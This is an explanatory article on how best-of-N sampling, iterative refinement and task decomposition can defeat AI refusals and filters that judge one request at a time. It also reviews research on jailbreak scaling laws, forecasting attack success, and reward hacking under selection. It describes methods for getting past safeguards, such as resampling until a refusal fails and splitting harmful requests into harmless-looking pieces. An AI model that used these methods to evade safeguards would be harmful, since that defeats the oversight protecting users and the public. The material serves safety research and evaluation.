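# How selecting and combining many model outputs can defeat safeguards on single outputs

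## What is an outer selection loop?

An outer selection loop is a process outside an AI model that collects many outputs from the model, scores them, and keeps, revises or combines some of them. A person can run one by hand, by asking a chatbot the same question several times and copying out the best reply, but usually a short program runs it. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, give replies that vary by chance from one request to the next, so people commonly use these loops to get better code or advertisements from them. The loops matter for safety because many safeguards check one request or one answer at a time. Someone who collects hundreds of answers and controls what happens to them afterwards can end up with material that the model would not have given in any single answer.

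Suppose a bakery wants a slogan for a small sign. A script sends a language model the same request, "write a slogan for a bakery", 100 times, counts the letters in each reply and keeps the shortest. The model is the generator. The script is the selector, which is the person or program that scores the outputs and decides which to keep. The score is the letter count, and lower is better. The chosen slogan will be much shorter than a typical reply because the selector applied a goal that was not in the request. Someone who inspected the requests could not tell that the slogan was for a small sign.

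*Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization with Generative Models and Adaptive Testing* (Lee, Samson and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial loop of this kind, which Meta uses for advertising texts. A language model proposes five variants of a text that a person wrote, and a second, small model, trained on the results of past advertising experiments, ranks them. The language model then receives the ranking and writes five more, and the small model ranks all ten. The best variant from each of several such runs goes to a human reviewer, and the texts that pass enter a live test, where the winner is chosen by how real users respond. In the main test, with 50 texts, the best machine-written one drew 45.1% more engagement than the best human one. (The machine had 40 entries and the humans ten, which may explain some of the lead.) The text that the small model ranked highest finished 43rd, but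 its top thirty included five of the six texts that beat every human entry, so a crude score was good enough to produce a strong shortlist for a more reliable selector.

The language model in Meta's loop did not change, so anyone who retested it after the loop finished would be testing the same model as before. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) treats selection as a form of optimization, alongside training, which changes a model's parameters, and prompt revision, which changes its standing instructions. Selection can leave the model alone and change only which answers are returned. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) likewise separates methods that alter a model during use from methods that use extra computation for sampling and search, which typically leave no lasting change.

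The selector's mistakes shape the result as much as its goal does. Wahi gives the example of a scorer that rewards length without properly checking correctness. Selection will then favour long-winded answers, even if nobody wanted them or knew about the flaw, because the high-scoring answers are the ones kept.

In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) used a random selector, rather than the model, to choose each answer. Two open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, read a factual record, such as an equipment log, and then a yes-or-no question about it. In most cases they gave the true answer the higher probability. The selector then picked at random between the true and false answers and returned the false one about 53% of the time, roughly what a coin toss would give. The returned answer was determined by the selector, so an observer could learn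 almost nothing about the model from it. Shkolnikov made the selector's job easier by supplying both answers. An ordinary selector can keep only what the generator produces, a limit that the formulas for selection make exact.

### Safeguards that judge one request or answer

A single-output safeguard is a refusal or filter based on one request or one answer alone. Developers build refusal into the model itself after the main training. They train it further on examples of harmful requests followed by refusals, or reward the kinds of reply that human or AI raters prefer, until it declines such requests. An input filter is a separate program, often another language model used as a classifier, that reads a request before the model answers. An output filter reads the answer, in some systems while the model is still writing it, and can stop it before it reaches the user. Frontier Model Forum's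 *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) covers all of these in its review of practice among the leading AI developers that belong to the Forum.

The Frontier Model Forum credits one set of trained classifiers, from Anthropic, with withstanding thousands of hours of work by human testers looking for a universal jailbreak, a way of asking that would defeat the safeguard whatever the request. But trained refusal and both kinds of filter assume that harm is visible in a single request or answer. In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) trace this assumption to the design of standard defenses, which look for a harmful request inside a single context window, the text a model reads at once. The Forum also acknowledges that classifiers made by instructing a language model can fail to detect misuse when it is split into harmless-looking pieces or spread across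 several accounts.

Adding more filters of the same type does not remove the assumption. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines defence-in-depth as several layers of independent safeguards, so that others remain when one fails. A trained refusal, an input filter and an output filter may well make random errors independently, but all three miss a pattern spread over forty conversations because each checks at most one conversation at a time.

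Whether a safeguard counts as single-output depends on how a provider uses it. A provider can run the same classifier on one message alone or on that message together with the user's earlier ones, and the Forum says detection systems can analyse conversation history and past interactions. The problem described here arises when the classifier checks each message alone.

### Three forms of loop

Repeated sampling, or best-of-N, draws N outputs and keeps the one that scores highest. The bakery script is an example with N = 100. It sends the same request each time and uses nothing from earlier replies, so it could send all 100 requests at once. All the gain comes from the number of draws and the variety of the replies. A safeguard may be able to recognise a harmful answer and still fail against this kind of loop, because it has to be right every time.

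Iterative refinement writes each new attempt using information about how the last one did, such as the draft itself, its score, or a ranking of several drafts. Meta's advertising system does this once, between the first five variants and the second five. The attempts have to run in order, and later ones can inherit mistakes as well as improvements. How much a mistake affects later attempts depends on where the loop stores it. Wahi points out that a misleading explanation inside one round of refinement may spoil one answer, whereas a misleading instruction saved to a shared prompt can spoil a whole class of later answers.

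Decomposition splits a task into parts that each look harmless, then combines the answers. For example, a teacher could ask separately for ten facts about rivers, ten facts about mountains and a page layout, then assemble a geography quiz from replies that were not quizzes themselves. The content of the answers accumulates, and the teacher selects which facts to use. When the task is harmful, decomposition creates a different problem from repeated sampling, because a filter could judge every part correctly and still miss the harm in the whole. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024) base their account of the risk on this difference in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*. They distinguish between an adversary who tries to force the model to produce one forbidden output and one who tries to infer forbidden knowledge from many permitted outputs.

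The forms can be combined. Meta's system samples in parallel, refines once and then selects again. Someone who decomposes a task can sample each part repeatedly.

### Two totals and one salary

Permitted answers can reveal a forbidden one when combined. Suppose a company's salary database reports only group totals and refuses any question about fewer than five people. It reports that the ten people in a department earn 520,000 together, and that the nine besides the newest employee earn 465,000. The rule allows both answers, but subtracting one from the other gives the newest employee's salary, 55,000.

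Database researchers knew about this problem long before language models existed. In 1983, Denning and Schlorer's *Inference Controls for Statistical Databases* described almost the same case, in which a department with one female professor publishes the total salary of all its professors and the total for the men. This is now usually called a differencing attack, as in *Differencing Attack*, a page of OpenDP's documentation for its privacy software. An obvious repair is to refuse questions about very large groups as well as very small ones, because the people left out of a very large group form a small one. Denning and Schlorer judged this control trivial to implement but easy to subvert when used alone.

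Denning and Schlorer also sorted the available controls into two types, a distinction that closely fits language models. A memoryless control evaluates each question without any record of earlier ones. An audit-based control keeps a log and checks whether the new answer, combined with those already released, would expose somebody. A single-output safeguard is memoryless. The drawbacks of keeping a log also became clear early. One audit-based rule refused any question about a group that shared more than a few people with an earlier group. It stopped this kind of subtraction, but once the database had released a total for everyone, the rule had to refuse nearly every other statistic. Denning and Schlorer dismissed it as having no practical interest.

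Asking more questions can expose nearly everyone instead of just one person. *Exposed! A Survey of Attacks on Private Data* (Dwork, Smith and colleagues) reviews proofs that, for a table of n people who each have one secret yes-or-no fact, about n statistics can be enough to recover almost every secret if their error is well below 1/√n. For 10,000 people, that means an error well below one percentage point.

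Written answers can't be subtracted as neatly, so whoever combines them has to judge which parts are correct and how they fit together, and may lack the knowledge to do it. This is one reason researchers measure a loop's final result as well as the number of answers it obtained.

### Terms for measuring attacks and defenses

Attack success rate is the share of test tasks on which a safeguard fails within a stated number of attempts. The rate should be reported with that number, because a safeguard that fails on 20% of tasks within one attempt is much weaker than one that fails on 20% within a thousand. Glukhov and colleagues object that evaluators normally count a success only when the model returns an explicitly forbidden output, so the measure can miss harm that an adversary pieces together from permitted outputs. They propose comparing what the adversary can answer before and after the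 exchange with the model.

That comparison is close to uplift, which is how much a safeguarded model adds to what the attacker could do without it. Brown and colleagues calculate uplift as the share of harmful tasks completed with the strong, guarded model's help minus the share that a weak, unguarded model completes alone. If the weak model completes 30% of the tasks alone and 45% with the strong model's help, the uplift is 15 percentage points. They found that web searches and unguarded open-weight models were enough to solve most tasks in existing safety tests. On tasks like those, an attack can have a high success rate but almost no uplift.

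A trajectory is the ordered series of requests, answers and actions in which a pattern may appear. A stateful defense stores earlier interactions and uses them to evaluate new ones, so it covers the trajectory, or as much of it as the provider can link together. For this purpose, Brown and colleagues make the substantial assumption that a provider can trace a person's requests to one stable account.

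Detectors need further measures, because a detector that flags everyone catches all misuse. Recall is the share of real misuse that the detector flags, and precision is the share of its flags that are real misuse. The false positive rate is the share of harmless conversations or users that it flags. Suppose ten of 10,000 conversations are misuse, and a detector flags eight of those ten and 100 harmless ones. Its recall is 80% and its false positive rate is about 1%, but its precision is only about 7% (8 out of 108), so more than nine in ten of the conversations it flags are harmless. The Frontier Model Forum describes a trade-off between recall and precision in all such systems, with high-recall ones often refusing harmless requests.

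### Loops run by users and loops built into agents

In the bakery example, the user runs the loop. The company that provides the model receives requests and returns answers, while the scores, the rejected drafts and the final choice stay on the user's computer. The provider can therefore have trouble telling a loop's requests from those of a busy office.

Other loops are built into products. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term "AI agent" for a system that carries out complex tasks adaptively, using tools and acting on its environment with little or no human oversight. The model is surrounded by a harness, ordinary software that calls it repeatedly. Shkolnikov describes a harness that returned observations to the model, kept state between calls and continued until it met a stopping condition set from outside. A coding agent does iterative refinement when it writes a program,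 runs the tests and rewrites the program until the tests pass, with the test suite as its selector.

In such an agent, the test results usually go back into the text that the model reads, so the model has at least some information about what the selector rewards. The harness can also log every step in order, so its operator can examine the whole trajectory. A model provider that operates the harness can use this log for a stateful defense, but if a user runs a private harness that calls the provider's model, the provider sees only a stream of requests.

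It can also be unclear whether an agent's persistence comes from the model or from the harness, the software that keeps calling the model. Shkolnikov suggests removing the harness. If the persistence stops, the harness was its source.

The two arrangements can be nested. For example, a user may run the same agent twenty times and keep the best run. Each of the twenty outputs is then a full trajectory, which Wahi's definition of an output allows.

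## How much can selection alone change what comes out?

Suppose a model gives some unusual kind of answer with probability p each time it receives a request. If the draws are independent, meaning that one result does not change the odds for the next, all N of them miss with probability (1 − p)^N, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^N. With p = 0.001, this chance is about 9.5% for 100 draws, 63% for 1,000 and 95% for 3,000. While N times p is small, doubling the draws nearly doubles the chance. Later draws add less because an earlier one is more likely to have already succeeded.

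The formula counts a success if any output contains the right answer, a measure researchers call coverage. A loop that has to return one answer also needs a selector that can pick out the right one, and selection often fails.

### How the kept answers differ from ordinary ones

Best-of-N changes the distribution of answers without changing the model. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) uses a toy model that gives its worst reply 30% of the time, its middle reply 60% and its best reply 10%. Best-of-10 returns the best reply if it appears at least once in ten draws, so that reply's share rises from 10% to 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. It returns the worst reply only if all ten draws produce it, so that reply's share falls from 30% to about six in a million.

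For an answer y, F(y) is the probability that a single draw scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) is the probability that it scores lower. If no two different answers have the same score, best-of-N keeps y with probability F(y)^N − F⁻(y)^N. Selection can therefore multiply the probability of any one answer by at most N.

The usual measure of the overall change is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average, over kept answers, of the logarithm of each answer's new probability divided by its old one. Zero means no change, and with natural logarithms the unit is the nat. For best-of-N, the standard formula is ln N − (N − 1)/N. The derivation ranks each answer by u, the share of ordinary draws that it beats. Ordinary draws are spread evenly between 0 and 1, while the best of N has density N·u^(N−1). That density is also the ratio of new to old probability, so the log ratio is ln N + (N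 − 1) ln u. The average of ln u over the kept answers is −1/N, which gives the formula.

At N = 1,000 this gives about 5.9 nats, so a kept answer is typically about 370 times as probable as it was in a single draw. At N = 1,000,000 it gives 12.8 nats, so drawing a thousand times as many outputs only slightly more than doubles the divergence.

The derivation assumes that the N draws rarely repeat an answer. Earlier papers had treated the formula as exact, but Beirami and colleagues proved that it is only an upper bound. It is nearly exact for long free text, where answers are unlikely to repeat, but it overestimates the divergence once N is much larger than 1 divided by the probability of the best answer. For example, if the model is a fair coin and heads scores higher, best-of-N soon returns heads almost every time, and the divergence can never exceed ln 2, about 0.69 nats. The formula gives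 5.9 at N = 1,000 and keeps growing. For requests with one obvious answer, such as the capital of France, the same gap appears within about 20 draws.

Some loops instead draw answers until one passes a threshold. This removes the failing answers and keeps the relative odds of the passing ones. Beirami and colleagues show that if a fraction w of ordinary answers passes, the divergence is ln(1/w) and the loop needs 1/w draws on average. If one answer in a thousand passes, the divergence is 6.9 nats and the loop needs 1,000 draws on average.

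### Rare answers and shared failures

If p is zero, the success formula gives zero for every N. Language models assign some tiny probability to almost any text, so the limit is usually how many draws someone can make. An answer with a probability of one in a billion takes about a billion draws. Trying many different systems does not always help either. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) counted 26 problems, out of the 500 in the standard software test SWE-bench Verified, that none of 175 submitted AI systems had solved.

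Repeated attempts can also help less than the formula predicts. In Iyengar's data, a small open-weight model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, had an average success rate of 27% per attempt across 128 competition mathematics problems. At that rate, the formula predicts that ten attempts will solve 96% of the problems. They actually solved 61%, which is what three attempts would achieve if every problem were equally hard. The model almost never solved 44 of the problems, so all ten attempts at one of those usually failed.

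If repeated attempts at one problem are independent, the formula is right for that problem. Applying it to a set of problems using their average p overestimates success whenever p varies between them. Suppose p is 50% for half the problems and zero for the rest. The average is 25%, so the formula predicts 94% success in ten draws, but the true figure is 50%. The same complication affects growth curves measured on safeguards.

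Adding a second model helps less than expected, because models tend to fail on the same problems. Iyengar found a correlation of 0.80 between the solve rates of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and another small model, Gemma-7B. Mixing the two added 1.6 percentage points, whereas it would have added about five if their failures had been independent.

### Scorers that pass wrong answers

If a checker passes every correct answer but also 1% of wrong ones, then in the earlier example with p = 0.001, 1,000 draws will produce on average one correct answer that passes and ten wrong ones that do. A loop that returns one of the passing answers at random will be right only about 9% of the time, even though the draws include a correct answer 63% of the time. More draws do not help, because they add right and wrong answers in the same proportion. Iyengar gives the exact chance of returning a correct answer as (a/s)(1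 − (1 − s)^N), where a is the probability that a draw is both correct and accepted, s is the probability that it is accepted at all, and N is the number of draws. As N grows, this levels off at a/s, the checker's precision. Reaching even 50% here would require a checker that passes no more than about one in a thousand wrong answers.

The ceiling applies to a loop that returns one answer based on a single check, unlike Meta's advertising system, which used a live test to make the final choice.

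*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (Hou, 2026) measured the damage done by selecting answers with an unreliable checker. A one-billion-parameter model answered 512 school mathematics questions 32 times each. Hou then selected from those same answers using a checker whose verdicts were randomly flipped at a chosen rate.

| How the answer was selected | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
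| No selection | 20.9% |
| Most common answer | 45.5% |
| Perfect checker | 77.2% |
| Checker with 10% of verdicts flipped | 53.1% |
| Checker with 30% flipped | 28.7% |
| Checker with 50% flipped | 21.1% |
| Check of the answer's format only | 21.3% |

The perfect checker exactly matched the coverage of the 32 samples. Flipping one verdict in ten removed 43% of the possible gain. Such errors do the most damage on hard questions. When only 5% of the answers are right, a 10% flip rate lets through about two wrong answers for every right one. The format check made no random errors, but it measured something only weakly related to correctness and did no better than a coin toss.

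Choosing the most common answer requires no checker, but it can't find answers the model rarely gives. On Iyengar's mathematics problems, its accuracy stayed near 43%, even though thousands of samples included a correct answer for 98% of the problems.

Using several AI judges is another remedy, but it works only when their mistakes differ. On one set of mathematics problems, a third of the 11,015 wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of eight judge models. Taking the majority of nine verdicts instead of a single verdict changed final accuracy by no more than 0.3 points. On a set of difficult science questions, where the judges shared fewer errors, taking the majority added 4.8 points at N = 64.

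Programmers' unit tests, which run a program on a few sample inputs, are imperfect checkers too. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) let models retry short programming tasks until the ordinary tests passed, then ran a much larger set of tests on the results. The weaker models' passing programs were wrong more often. For several of those models, unlimited retries could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, then a leading model. When the penalty for a wrong program was four times the reward for a right one, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models in that comparison.

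Iyengar's results on the same kind of task are compatible with this finding, although they look like the opposite. Wrong programs from GPT-4o passed the tests 31% of the time, compared with 1.5% for wrong programs from a weak model. But a strong model makes far fewer mistakes, so a smaller share of its passing programs can be wrong. For example, if a strong model is right 90 times in 100 and three of its ten mistakes pass, about 3% of its passing programs are wrong. If a weak model is right ten times in 100 and one or two of its 90 mistakes pass, the share is about 12%.

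An answer that passes only after many failed attempts is more likely to be wrong than one that passes early. Easy tasks tend to pass within a few attempts, as Stroebl and colleagues point out, so the tasks that remain are mostly hard ones, on which false passes are more likely. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) reports the same pattern in mathematics, where human experts rechecked answers that a program had accepted. This does not apply to a checker that never passes a wrong answer, such as a program that verifies formal proofs.

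### When more draws make the result worse

As N grows, success on a given task levels off with a pass-or-fail checker but can fall with a graded score. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large reward model, a program trained to predict which answers people prefer, as a stand-in for true quality. They trained smaller reward models on its judgments and used those to select answers. As N increased, the large model's score for the selected answers rose and then fell. Their fitted curve for this score is d(α − βd), where d is the square root of the divergence and α and β depend on the scorer. They fitted it to data up to N = 1,000 and then tested it up to N = 60,000.

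The decline is slow because divergence grows only with the logarithm of N. The curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, where the divergence is four times as large. If the peak came at N = 100, the gain would not disappear until N reached about five million.

Gao and colleagues separate two kinds of scorer error. The first is random noise, which makes the improvement from selection look larger than it is. If noise accounts for half the variation in scores, about half of the apparent improvement is real. In their simple model, noise alone never lowers the true score. The true score falls only if the scorer is systematically wrong about unusual answers, which is the second kind of error. For the scorer that rewards length, longer answers may have been better throughout its training data, but the extremely long ones that a large search finds are not.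 *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) uses "reward hacking" only for this second case, in which true quality drops while the score and the divergence keep rising.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) proved a theorem describing this pattern in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*. Their bound on the shortfall from a good comparison model has two parts. One shrinks roughly as 1/N, where N is the number of draws, because more draws make a good answer more likely to appear. The other grows as √N times the scorer's typical error. They also constructed cases in which the loss does grow this way, and found that accuracy on school mathematics rose and then fell as N increased.

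Huang and colleagues also concluded that best-of-N is inferior to a more complicated method even at its best N. Sriraman and Block (2026) dispute this in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*. They measure success by how often the kept answer beats an ordinary one, and by that standard best-of-N with a well-chosen N is as good as any method. They agree that too large an N still does harm. Choosing N well is difficult, since someone who can't measure true quality may have no way to tell when a larger N starts to make the results worse.

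A better scorer postpones the problem. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated the experiment with newer models, up to 300,000 training comparisons for the scorer and N up to 8,192. The achievable gain grew roughly as the square root of the divergence or of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever was smaller. The paper's theory also limits the gain from even a perfect scorer. If answer quality follows a bell curve, the kept answer is on average at most about 3.4 standard deviations above the mean at N = 1,000, and 5.1 at N = 1,000,000.

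### Does the selector become the optimizer?

The distribution of kept answers depends only on the model's original probabilities, the scorer's ranking and the number of draws, N. If the bakery script favored longer slogans, the same model and request would produce the longest slogan instead of the shortest. With enough draws, the loop returns the highest-scoring answer that the model can produce. Best-of-N is also an efficient optimizer. In Beirami and colleagues' examples, it came close to the best win rate that any method could reach at the same divergence from the original model.

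But the phrase exaggerates how much the selector contributes. Choosing one answer out of 1,000 supplies at most ln 1,000 nats of information, about the same as ten yes-or-no decisions. Specifying a page of text takes far more. The model supplies the rest of the information, including whatever knowledge the page contains.

Selection also resembles training less than the phrase suggests. Gao and colleagues describe best-of-N as searching "very locally" around the original model. Every draw starts from that same model, whereas each training step builds on the one before. Loops that feed results back share this advantage with training. The same scorer can therefore have different effects in the two settings. When Hou trained a model using the checker with 10% of its verdicts flipped, two runs kept 91% and 106% of the gain from an accurate checker, while selection kept 57%. Hou's explanation is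 that training averages the errors over many answers, while selection relies on one. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a scorer that ranks every answer correctly is always the best choice for best-of-N, but can be worse for training than a less accurate one.

The loop optimizes the score, so its power depends on how easily a selector can recognise what its user wants. A short program can usually distinguish a refusal from an answer, but distinguishing a correct answer from a plausible wrong one is much harder without an answer key. A loop may therefore be far better at getting past refusals than at returning correct answers.

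## How does the chance of a safeguard failing grow with the number of attempts?

When researchers test safeguards against repeated sampling, the attack success rate often keeps climbing for thousands of attempts, but more slowly than it would if every attempt had the same chance of success. Hughes and colleagues reported in 2024 that the growth roughly followed a power law for most of the leading models they tested. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) restates the fitted form as −log(ASR) = aN^(−b), where ASR is the attack success rate averaged over all test tasks, N is the number of attempts per task, and a and b are constants that differ from model to model. Multiplying N by ten therefore always divides −log(ASR) by the same factor.

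Once ASR is close to 1, −log(ASR) nearly equals 1 − ASR, the share of tasks on which the safeguard still holds. The constant b sets how fast this share shrinks. With b = 0.3, for example, each tenfold increase in attempts halves −log(ASR). A safeguard that failed on 5% of tasks at the first attempt would then fail on about 22% within ten attempts, 47% within 100, 69% within 1,000 and 83% within 10,000.

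### Why the average grows more slowly than any single task

Schaeffer and colleagues pointed out that this result is puzzling. If each attempt at one task succeeds with the same probability p, the safeguard survives N attempts with probability (1 − p)^N, which shrinks exponentially as N grows. At p = 0.01, it survives 100 attempts 37% of the time and 1,000 attempts only 0.004% of the time. Under a power law with b = 0.3, going from 100 to 1,000 attempts would only have roughly halved the 37%.

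They then examined each task separately, using Hughes's data on 159 harmful test requests and another team's data on 128 mathematics problems. Every task followed its own exponential curve, even where the average over all the tasks followed a power law. They attribute this to enormous differences in p between tasks. The easy tasks succeed within a few attempts, after which the average depends on a small number of very hard ones.

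An invented example with three equal groups of tasks shows the effect. The last column gives the result if every task had the average p.

| Attempts | Tasks with p = 0.1 | Tasks with p = 0.01 | Tasks with p = 0.001 | Average of the three groups | All tasks at p = 0.037 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 3.7% | 3.7% |
| 10 | 65% | 10% | 1% | 25% | 31% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 63% | 10% | 58% | 98% |
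| 1,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 63% | 88% | over 99.9% |

Each group goes from mostly safe to mostly broken within about a hundredfold increase in attempts. The average changes much more gradually because the groups break at different numbers of attempts.

With many tasks instead of three groups, after N attempts the safeguard has usually failed on tasks with p well above 1/N and usually still holds on tasks with p well below it. The share of tasks on which it still holds is therefore roughly the share with p below 1/N. If the share of tasks with p below some small value x is proportional to x^b, the share on which the safeguard still holds is proportional to N^(−b), which is the power law. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that this kind of tail near zero always produces a power law and that, under mild conditions, only this kind of tail does. When b is less than 1, tasks become denser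 as p approaches zero, which is what they mean by a heavy tail.

This also explains the one exception in Hughes's data, Llama 3 8B, which failed faster than any power law. Its safeguard failed on every request within the permitted number of attempts, so there was no group of very hard requests to slow the average down.

In an appendix, Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge a flaw in the data. Hughes's team stopped attempting each request after the first success or after 10,000 attempts, and ran the attempts in batches of 60, so they were not strictly independent. This flaw does not affect the proofs, but it may explain why two ways of estimating b agreed less well for the safeguard data than for the mathematics data.

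It is less clear why the tasks have this spread of difficulty. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that people who build test sets deliberately include a range from easy to hard, and that researchers are more likely to write about a neat power law than an untidy curve. If so, b depends on the test set as well as the model, so values of b measured on different test sets are not comparable.

The spread also means that a ranking based on single attempts can reverse as attempts increase. Suppose one safeguard always fails on 10% of tasks and never on the rest, while another fails 5% of the time on every task. With one attempt per task, the second fails half as often, but after 100 attempts it has failed at least once on over 99% of tasks, while the first is still at 10%. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026)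 reports a similar reversal between two attack methods used on the same model. The method with the lower success rate at one attempt had the higher rate by the fifteenth.

### Does the curve turn exponential at large N?

Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, argue that the curve combines the power law with an exponential decline. In their formula, the share of tasks on which the safeguard has not failed after N attempts is about C·N^(−ν)·e^(−μN), where C, ν and μ are constants. N^(−ν) is the power law, and e^(−μN) is the exponential decline, which disappears when μ is zero.

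The value of μ depends on the safest tasks. If some tasks have p arbitrarily close to zero, μ is zero and the power law continues indefinitely. If even the safest task has some minimum chance of failure, μ is roughly equal to that minimum and the exponential eventually dominates. With a minimum of 0.001, the exponential factor has little effect after 100 attempts, when it is 0.90, but it falls to 0.37 after 1,000 attempts and 0.00005 after 10,000.

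Halder and colleagues found that when the attack was weak or absent, the chance of the safeguard holding fell as a power law in the number of attempts. Under a strong attack, it fell faster than that for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, but still followed a power law for a stronger commercial model. They conclude that a strong enough attack leaves no request completely safe.

*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) gives a different reason for the turn. Any finite test set has a hardest task, and once the safeguard has failed on all the others, the average follows that task's exponential curve. The same happens in the three-group example, where the average rises gradually up to 1,000 attempts, but by 10,000 the safeguard still holds on only 0.0015% of tasks. This collapse is sudden because the example leaves out harder tasks. With a fourth equal group at p = 0.0001, the safeguard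 would still hold on 9% of tasks after 10,000 attempts.

To test this, Biroli made 10,000 attempts at each of 400 harmful test requests and then recalculated the curve for random subsets of the requests. Each subset followed the general curve until its hardest request dominated the result. Larger subsets took more attempts to reach that point.

Biroli also disputes the power law. The measured exponent, b in Hughes's formula, rose from about 0.1 at two attempts to more than 2 somewhere between 100 and 1,000 attempts, and did not level off. Biroli instead proposes that the logarithm of p follows a bell curve across tasks. Very hard tasks would then become rare faster than under a power law, and the exponent would rise slowly with the logarithm of N.

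In both papers, a smallest p above zero leads to an exponential turn. They differ on whether the model under attack sets that minimum or whether it comes only from the sample of requests. A turn seen on one test set cannot settle this, because a stronger attack raises the hardest request's p along with the others and so makes the turn come earlier under either explanation. Biroli's subsets are better evidence, and they favour the finite-set explanation for the curves measured so far, because a minimum set by the model would not keep falling as the test set grew. But Biroli used one collection of requests and small open-weight models, and describes the turn only as consistent with a finite test set. Larger collections could still reveal a minimum set by the model.

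Mistakes by the judge, the program that decides whether an answer counts as a failure, complicate both accounts. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000, then after 1,000 attempts per task it will have recorded a failure on 63% of the tasks, even if the model never failed. If it makes this mistake equally often on every task, no measured p can be lower than 0.001, and that lower limit makes the curve turn exponential.

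The choice of judge can have a large effect. On the same answers, one of Biroli's two judges flagged 4.4% as harmful and the other flagged 0.3%. In an audit of answers from one model, human reviewers agreed with 14% of the first judge's flags and 79% of the second's. For that model, the turn came at around 100 attempts when measured with the first judge, but had not come by 10,000 when measured with the second.

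### Forecasting from a small number of attempts

A developer who can run 100 attempts per task may want to know what would happen after 1,000. The simplest forecast uses the success rate observed on each task as its true p, but this is unreliable for hard tasks. A task with p = 0.01 has a 37% chance of producing no successes in 100 attempts, in which case the forecast chance of its safeguard failing is zero for any number of attempts.

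Feng and colleagues instead estimate how p is spread over the whole set of tasks, assuming that it follows a beta distribution, a family of curves between 0 and 1 with two adjustable constants, α and β. Near zero, such a curve has the power-law tail that Schaeffer and colleagues describe, with α in the role of b. To forecast the share of tasks on which the safeguard will not yet have failed after N attempts, they multiply the share after n attempts by (n/N)^α. If the safeguard has not failed on 40% of tasks after 100 attempts and α is 0.4, that share should fall to about 16% after 1,000.

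They tested the forecasting method on 159 harmful requests, using twelve combinations of two models, three attack methods and two judges. Forecasts for 1,000 attempts, based on 100, were wrong by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 for the simple method. The largest error was about six points, with a forecast of 82.5% and a true figure of 88.6%. Nine of the twelve forecasts were too low, so even the better method tended to make the safeguards look slightly stronger than they were.

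Another common method is to plot the average success rate on logarithmic scales and extend a straight line. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) found in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* that this performs badly when samples are scarce and sometimes forecasts success rates above 100%. The points on the line all come from the same attempts, so they are not independent, and some are much noisier than others. The early part of the curve can also be misleading. If a safeguard fails on 90 out of 100 tasks within ten attempts and hardly ever fails on the other ten tasks, a line fitted to those ten attempts will stay steep after the real curve has nearly flattened.

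Kazdan and colleagues also fit a beta distribution, directly to the number of successes on each task, and they allocate more of their attempts to the hardest tasks. Easy tasks provide little information about large N, because a task with p = 0.25 and one with p = 0.75 will both have had at least one success long before N gets that large. On sets of programming problems, mathematics problems and harmful requests, their forecasts were more accurate than those of the earlier methods.

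The assumed shape of the distribution matters more when the forecast covers more attempts. Biroli collected 300 answers to each of 100 versions of every request on two models, then used them to forecast the share of requests on which the safeguard would still hold after up to 10,000 versions with one answer each. The bell-curve forecast was typically wrong by a factor of about 1.2, while the forecast using Feng and colleagues' beta distribution was wrong by a factor of 1.7 on one model and 1.9 on the other. On the first model, the two forecasts had been equally accurate up to about 300 attempts, so an accurate forecast over few attempts does not show that the assumed shape is right.

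### Forecasting rare failures across many users

A provider with millions of users has a related problem, in which N counts different requests instead of repeated attempts at one. A test of 1,000 requests may contain no dangerous one even if 100,000 requests of the same kind would contain several. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict such failures before any have occurred.

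Their method relies on the fact that a request the model refuses nearly every time still has a small probability of producing something else. In most of their tests, they calculated the probability of one particular harmful output directly from the model instead of drawing thousands of answers. They took the ten requests with the highest probabilities and converted each probability p to −log(−log p). On this scale, extreme value theory predicts that the highest values will rise roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of requests. Extending the line gives the highest probability to expect in a much larger set of requests.

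Jones and colleagues used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the probability of failure for the worst request among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time, rising to 86% when they forecast from 900 requests to 90,000. The average error was equivalent to a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been far off.

A forecast that is too low is more dangerous than one that is too high, because it may lead a developer to release an unsafe model. These forecasts were too low 34% of the time. Forecasts from a bell curve fitted to all the requests, instead of only the ten most extreme, were too low 72% of the time.

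In a smaller test, the team drew real answers from the model and checked them for a telltale word. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the worst request would succeed more than half the time. This is closer to what a developer wants to know, although a single word is a rough sign of a harmful answer.

The total risk from many requests can be high even when no single request is likely to produce a harmful answer. If 100,000 requests each have a one in 50,000 chance of producing one, the chance that at least one does is about 86%. Jones and colleagues found this effect in their data.

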